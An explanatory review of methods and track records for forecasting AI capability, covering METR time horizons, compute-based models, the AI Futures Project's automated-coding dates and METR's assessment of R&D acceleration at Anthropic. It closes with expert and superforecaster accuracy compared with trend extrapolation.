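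The model does not treat research labour, human or AI, as a separate influence on algorithms. It therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding labour to the model makes no difference if labour grows at about the same rate as compute. If AI made research labour grow faster than compute, a slowdown in compute would have a smaller effect.

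### The Llama and Qwen test

If $\gamma$ is constant, then among models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes.

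A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within model families and benchmarks, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. After Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the share explained rose to 94.9%.

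They call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. It covers only two model families, and they inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. The test also compares models of different sizes with the algorithms held fixed, so it can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments. The predicted delays also depend on that link.

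### Delays if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. Projected spending grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the calendar trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Milestones reached before the slowdown are not delayed, and the most distant ones are delayed the most because more of the remaining growth happens at the slower rate.

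As long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, the two methods give the same forecast, as Sahal showed for Moore's and Wright's laws. A forecaster who used the compute model in February 2025 would therefore have predicted a time horizon of about 3.3 hours for February 2026, the same as the seven-month trend. The 2033 date is also a conditional forecast, since it depends on OpenAI's spending projections and assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate.

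The recent acceleration in the time horizon is the best available evidence on whether its link to compute is fixed, and it is evidence against a fixed link. Before the acceleration, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.4-fold a year. The time horizon's new doubling time of 129 days means sevenfold growth a year, so if the link were fixed, compute would also have had to grow about sevenfold a year. But growth in the capacity of AI chips sold worldwide slowed over the same period, although worldwide sales are a poor measure of one company's research compute.

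### Experiments and AI-assisted research

In this model, compute raises the time horizon through both experiments and training. A forecaster who tracks only training compute therefore assumes that the split between the two stays constant. If companies limit training runs while expanding experiments, training compute will grow more slowly than total research compute, and the forecast will be too low.

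AI may also have started to speed up research, which would violate the model's assumption about labour. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out additional compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam cites a different analysis, by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

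### The plateau hypothesis

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues used their logistic curve to argue that growth might soon level off. They had too few AI models to hold any out for testing, so the curve's close fit is only to the data used to estimate it.

The curve nevertheless implies that time horizons will level off at roughly 200 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which Ge and colleagues dated to 6 June 2025. On METR's original test, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, which puts the halfway point at roughly 100 minutes.

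Their data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025 and had a measured time horizon of 173 minutes. By the time they published, Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the same test, although its interval was wide enough to include the 200-minute ceiling. The next models exceeded the ceiling more clearly. The low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, converts to about 5.5 hours on the old version of the test, so the single curve failed within three months.

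Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies the abilities of basic language models by those gained from reasoning training. It is harder to reject because its inflection point for reasoning is June 2026, just when METR's measurements became too uncertain to reveal a slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show a slowdown either, since GPT-6 Astra's score was close to the extrapolated line.

METR rejects logistic fits because it sees no sign of slowing in the data, and without such a sign, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues say they set out to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The seven-month forecast did turn out to be fragile, but because progress was faster than it predicted, not slower.

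### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It allows the added difficulty per doubling to vary with human time, but in the same way for every model.

The relation between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

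Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility helped by repeatedly fitting their statistical models to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Their predictions were better than those of a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was in predictions for AI models of GPT-4's generation, which have time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so switching methods would change the scores since February 2025 only slightly.

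Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's estimates have grown exponentially. They calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting task difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly. METR's trend may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks the length of task an AI can complete.

That distinction matters for a forecast of one-month tasks because nobody knows how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans beyond 30 hours. If the relation has another flat stretch there, the time horizon could rise sharply with modest improvements in AI. If it is steep, the trend could slow even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

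### Benchmark tasks and real research

Companies' own records show how AI does on real work, as opposed to tests. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

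Naam argues from these data that METR's time horizons are much longer than those AI achieves in real work. By Naam's calculation, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming five points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

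METR had already accepted much of the criticism of its time horizon levels. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project, like newly hired contractors. In an experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with what would be expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR also found that AI success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

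The size of Naam's gap depends on which figures are compared. The 33-fold figure implies an 80% time horizon of about nine hours, longer than any METR has measured. METR's highest 80% measurement is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. A 15-fold gap would be within the range of the contractor experiment, although OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview and would probably have scored higher on METR's test. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

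The evidence that real work is improving more slowly is mixed. Suppose success at OpenAI falls with task length as it does in METR's test, with an 80% time horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% one. The rise from 23% to 46% would then mean the time horizon doubled 1.8 times in seven months, or once every four months, which is about as fast as METR's recent trend. Naam's slower growth is at the 80% level, where unclear requests and broken tools could cause many of the remaining failures even as the AI improves. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust their agents.

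Kwa and colleagues found similar growth on tidy and messy tasks, but all of those tasks had automatic scoring. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon and several other measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays a milestone by a fixed amount. A 33-fold gap adds five doublings, or about 21 months at one doubling every 129 days. A difference in growth rates matters more the further away the milestone is. An 80% time horizon of 16 minutes has to double 9.3 times to reach one working month, which would take 3.3 years at 129 days per doubling and 5.4 years at seven months. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when coding will be automated have to estimate both the gap and the growth rate.

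## The AI Futures Project's dates for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has been forecasting the date of automated coding since April 2025. It first used METR's time horizon as its indicator and later added two others. AI has not yet reached the milestone, so nobody can say which of the forecast dates were accurate, but the group's revisions show how much the dates depend on the forecasters' choices.

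### The milestones

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extends METR's time horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

In December 2025 the group switched to a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It can qualify even if human engineers are still faster or better at a few tasks.

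The forecasts also include two harder milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of a company's AI research, which makes its human researchers obsolete. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the original model. One of the main targets was a version in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

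$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-0.9} = 10d.$$

If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. The first ten doublings take 26 months and the next ten take nine. A forecaster could therefore overestimate today's time horizon by a factor of a thousand and still predict a date less than a year too early. A forecast like this depends much more on the assumed curve than on METR's measurements.

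The group justified the curve by arguing that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. This doesn't show that the doublings are already getting faster, or by how much.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder. They agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that publishing the model had been reasonable.

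The group rebuilt the model that December, and its median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the change came from a new way of modeling how AI speeds up AI research, and less came from new data. This supports titotal's view that the original dates were fragile, though it doesn't show they were too early.

### The December 2025 model

The new model tracks effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency that Whitfill and colleagues also use. Unlike theirs, it includes research labour, so AI can speed up its own development. The model works in a loop:

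1. The forecasters project the supply of computing power and human researchers. Growth in both may slow as companies run into limits on chips, money, energy and hiring.
2. Human engineers and AI agents together provide coding labour. AI does a growing share of the work as it improves.
3. Coding labour, computing power for experiments and "research taste" determine how fast algorithms improve. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments.
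4. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute. This makes AI more capable, and the loop returns to the second step.

In the model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold. The forecasters set this threshold by guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimating how much effective compute would produce that horizon. They run many simulations with different values, basing some values on data and the rest on judgment.

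Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland's date was later than the one from his simulations, mainly because he allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He put a 10% chance on arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on arrival after 2085.

### A faster trend and a lower threshold

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Both had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

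A plain exponential trend gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. If AI has an 80% time horizon of two hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 11.6 times under Kokotajlo's old assumptions, which takes 64 months. Under his new assumptions it must double 10 times, which takes 40 months. The faster doubling accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest.

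Some of the faster doubling may come from METR's new version of its test, which the group adopted at the same time. Costa's conversion between the two versions turns a doubling time of 5.5 months into 4.5 months, the value Lifland chose, even if AI progress has not sped up. The same improvement in AI also takes more doublings on the new scale, so the threshold should have gone up, but Kokotajlo lowered it. However, the conversion is uncertain, and new models had also kept up the fast trend.

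### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project never had a good way to choose the threshold, because it isn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite value would be enough. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways, which it calls anchors, to set the amount of effective compute required.

Its preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes exponential growth in uplift minus one. If uplift is $U_0$ today, $U^*$ is the uplift at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder, and uplift minus one doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

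$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one value at a time, using alternatives the group discussed.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
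|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months. Current uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. The estimate of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study whose results were probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The estimate of 4 is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026.

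There are good reasons to doubt the survey. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Taken literally, a fourfold uplift to all work would mean that an hour of technical staff's work with AI is worth as much to Anthropic as four hours without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely.

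The amount of code being merged suggests that coding agents have substantially increased output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if each line of code is worth as much as before. Other METR staff disagree. AI may also write longer code for the same job, which would make the true increase smaller.

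The growth rate of uplift has the same problem. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The growth rate is still correct if employees always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, but it is too high if they have become more enthusiastic over time.

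### Revenue

The other new anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The group models revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. In past data, revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points. In August the group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, so by simple extrapolation revenue would grow tenfold each year.

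A forecast based on the ECI instead of the calendar can respond if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But as long as the index rises steadily, the two methods give the same result, as Moore's and Wright's laws do when production grows exponentially.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. A hundredfold increase would take two years at the past rate of tenfold a year, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 years at fivefold.

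### Why agreement between the anchors is weak evidence

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three anchors gave nearly the same date. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the parameters without calculating the results. The group acknowledged that its members might still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

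Someone who expects automated coding around 2028 can easily find a five-month doubling time more plausible than a two-month or ten-month one, without doing any arithmetic. The anchors also share most of the model. They set different thresholds, but the same projections of computing power and research progress determine when AI reaches them, so an error in those projections moves all three dates together.

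The agreement among the three anchors may add little information because their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the three anchors provide as much information as 1.15 independent forecasts, according to the formula for pooling correlated series. The 0.8 is a guess, but even a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to only 1.5 independent forecasts.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

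The rise from 65% partly reflects a different set of predictions. The August grading left out benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and computing predictions for late 2025, whose dates had passed. It also left out the computing budget of the scenario's largest Chinese company, for lack of data.

When progress averaged 65% of the predicted pace, the individual measures differed widely. The group put uplift at only 17% of what it had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. The uplift score is low partly because the group corrected its starting point. It now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Of these measures, uplift bears most directly on when coding will be automated.

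The group judged its description of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. Its largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which rose less in surveys than the group had predicted. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR produced better evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

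METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to METR, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old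 rate. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend.

Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If Kokotajlo's uplift model started from 12 instead of 2, the Automated Coder would be four months away. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. For example, researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

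METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It also gave reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. But further automation of research could speed up progress again.

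Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and state whether they relied on redacted material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

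The investigation therefore gives forecasters a useful estimate but no series they can use in a backtest. It also shows the limits of the companies' own publications. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published an update whose title says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying that METR's report was the biggest single influence on the update. If METR is right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August the group had still thought events were running behind the scenario.

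The table keeps the milestones separate, because the headline dates are not all for the same event.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028, with 2027 the most likely year | Later than Kokotajlo |
| 2025, original model | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
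| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | 2027 (previously about 2030) |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors |

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives the April 2025 dates in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do everything an Automated Coder can, so the November forecast implies that automated coding will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

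The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 and then earlier three times in a row. Under the revision test, such a run suggests that the forecasters react slowly to news. Four revisions are far too few for the regression, and the last one is hard to measure because the milestone changed. The run is still notable because an efficient forecaster's expected date usually drifts later as time passes without the event happening.

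If a forecaster uses information efficiently, a probability that starts at $p$ has at most a $p/q$ chance of ever reaching $q$. In December 2025 Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, so suppose he gave it 15% by the end of 2027. If he was forecasting efficiently, that 15% had at most a 30% chance of ever rising to 50%. It did so within 11 months, which is somewhat surprising but could easily be luck.

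Mowshowitz makes a stronger case that forecasters reacted slowly. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had publicly estimated that its progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, and people at the leading companies had publicly described the same trend. Forecasters who believed them would have had less to revise in November. But it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside investigation than to a company's own account, and METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration. Mowshowitz also thinks that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

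The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work also matters here, because an Automated Coder would have to do all of a company's coding, including the parts with unclear instructions and no automatic test.

### Obstacles to scoring the forecasts

As of December 2026, the Automated Coder forecasts cannot yet be compared with an outcome. If Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave less probability to 2026 than Kokotajlo's did, an interim score would favour Lifland's, even if automated coding arrives in 2027. Readers can use the group's other predictions, about revenue or benchmarks, to check whether its general picture is sound, but not whether it chose the right threshold.

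It may also be hard to tell when a company has reached the milestone. The definition depends on what the company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, a choice no company is likely to face. Outsiders would have to infer the answer from hiring, internal records or interviews, and METR's investigation shows how much of that evidence a company may withhold.

Since August 2026 the dates have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If the leading companies slow down in 2027 and automated coding has not arrived by the end of that year, the November forecast could still have been right about what would have happened without a slowdown.

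## Experts and superforecasters against simple extrapolation

Nobody can score the AI Futures Project's dates yet, but hundreds of other people have forecast benchmark scores, revenue and spending for years that have now passed. Forecasters who use judgement can look at chip orders, research papers and share prices as well as the trend. If they do no better than the trend, either the extra information was of little use or they used it badly. Their record isn't enough to tell which, so it tests leading indicators only indirectly.

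### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems of which the best AI then solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) describes such results as being in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions. The record had stayed near 7% since the benchmark came out earlier in 2021, so extending the trend would have given an even worse forecast of roughly 7%.

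Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for mid-2023. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, slightly below the median forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly above its own median forecast. Simple rules would have missed the MATH score by more, since assuming no change gives 50% and repeating the previous year's gain on the logit scale gives 93%.

Steinhardt made these forecasts by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and extra training on mathematics, and estimating how much each would add. He identified most of the right sources but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The result favours technical judgement, though it covers only two benchmarks. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but were far off on MMLU.

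### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

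The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether an AI can answer questions about long texts.

| Question | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

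Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters were further off on every AI question. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' greater optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

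Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. These medians may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but there was no evidence that they beat continuing the trend. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules are hard to beat, so the overall result provides little evidence about AI in particular.

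For the AI questions, the right trend to extrapolate isn't obvious. Extrapolating MATH scores from before Minerva would have given a forecast of about 7% for 2024, while including Minerva and repeating the same annual gain would have given over 99%. The AI experts' median forecast was 80%, according to Steinhardt. The superforecasters had missed Minerva's result, so they first gave only a 5% chance to any score above 55%. They later raised their forecasts.

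The Olympiad result had no series of past scores to extend. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a forum post written after the event, extends METR's time-horizon trend instead. Three doublings raise a 20-minute horizon to 160 minutes, which exceeds the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. A reader replied that once a result is known, it is easy to adjust the model to fit it. METR published its trend only in 2025, too late for anyone in the tournament to use.

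### Spending on the largest training run

Participants in the tournament also forecast how much the computing for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI put the largest training run at $60 million in 2023, so the superforecasters' figure was too low more than a year before the deadline.

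One team noted that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Epoch AI later estimated from past data that spending on the largest runs would grow by 34–91% a year. The table applies that range to the team's figure, a calculation that was not part of the tournament. It also shows a projection, quoted by another team, of the much faster trend OpenAI described in 2018.

| Method | Largest run, in millions of dollars |
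|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, end of 2024 | 35 |
| Experts' median, end of 2024 | 60 |
| $10 million in October 2022, growing by 34–91% a year to the end of 2024 | 19–41 |
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, continued to 2023–24 | 200,000 |

The superforecasters' forecast is within the range of the moderate trend. Growing from $10 million to $35 million in just over two years requires a rate of about 78% a year, so they did not assume slow short-term growth. Their main error was probably the starting value. A trend starting from $60 million in 2023 would have given $80–115 million a year later.

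Forecasts of the price of computing had the same problem. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that some participants used old data and unknowingly predicted future prices above the current ones. By 2023, a dollar already bought more computation than the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Part of this gap may exist because the question asked about retail prices, and large companies pay perhaps a half to a third as much.

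### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later, but actual results have already passed a few of them.

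In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so solving a few more raised the score sharply. A reader pointed out that the previous leaders had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of no change would have been 7%, so the experts were closer to the actual score.

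The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon allows a better comparison with a trend. On 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026. The trend rows are new calculations that start from the 20 April figure.

| Forecast | End of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour time horizon |
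|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 129 days | 5.9 hours | February 2027 |

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2026 nearly matched METR's original seven-month doubling trend, although METR had already published the faster rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other figure for that model, about four hours, is right, the record has passed all three medians.

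The experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Their median forecasts imply slightly more than one doubling in the eight months to the end of 2026, then about the same amount of progress over the next three or four years. Some of this caution may be about measurement. An AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% time horizon of 32 to 48 hours, which METR's current tasks can't measure reliably.

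The panel also forecast modest growth in investment. The median expert expected private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030, or 12% a year. The panel forecast that the capacity of very large data centres would grow from 36 to 92 gigawatts over the same six years, or 17% a year. Capital spending by the four biggest hyperscalers grew by 73% in 2025, but it is a different measure from either series, so it can't be used to score these forecasts.

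Experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, according to Live Science. If the chance of success were constant from year to year, the experts' forecast would correspond to about a 7% chance by that date.

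Expert judgement has so far done better than trend extrapolation on employment. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, while the trend implied 6.8%. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) cites a study that found white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Some of that fall came before the experts answered, but they have been right so far to expect less growth than the trend implied.

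### The yearly surveys

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for forecasts about 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports 421 respondents. Some starting values changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The table uses the later values and adds trend forecasts where possible. The trend forecasts for the first three benchmarks are from Pimpale and colleagues. OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.

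| Question | Starting value | Respondents' median | Trend forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
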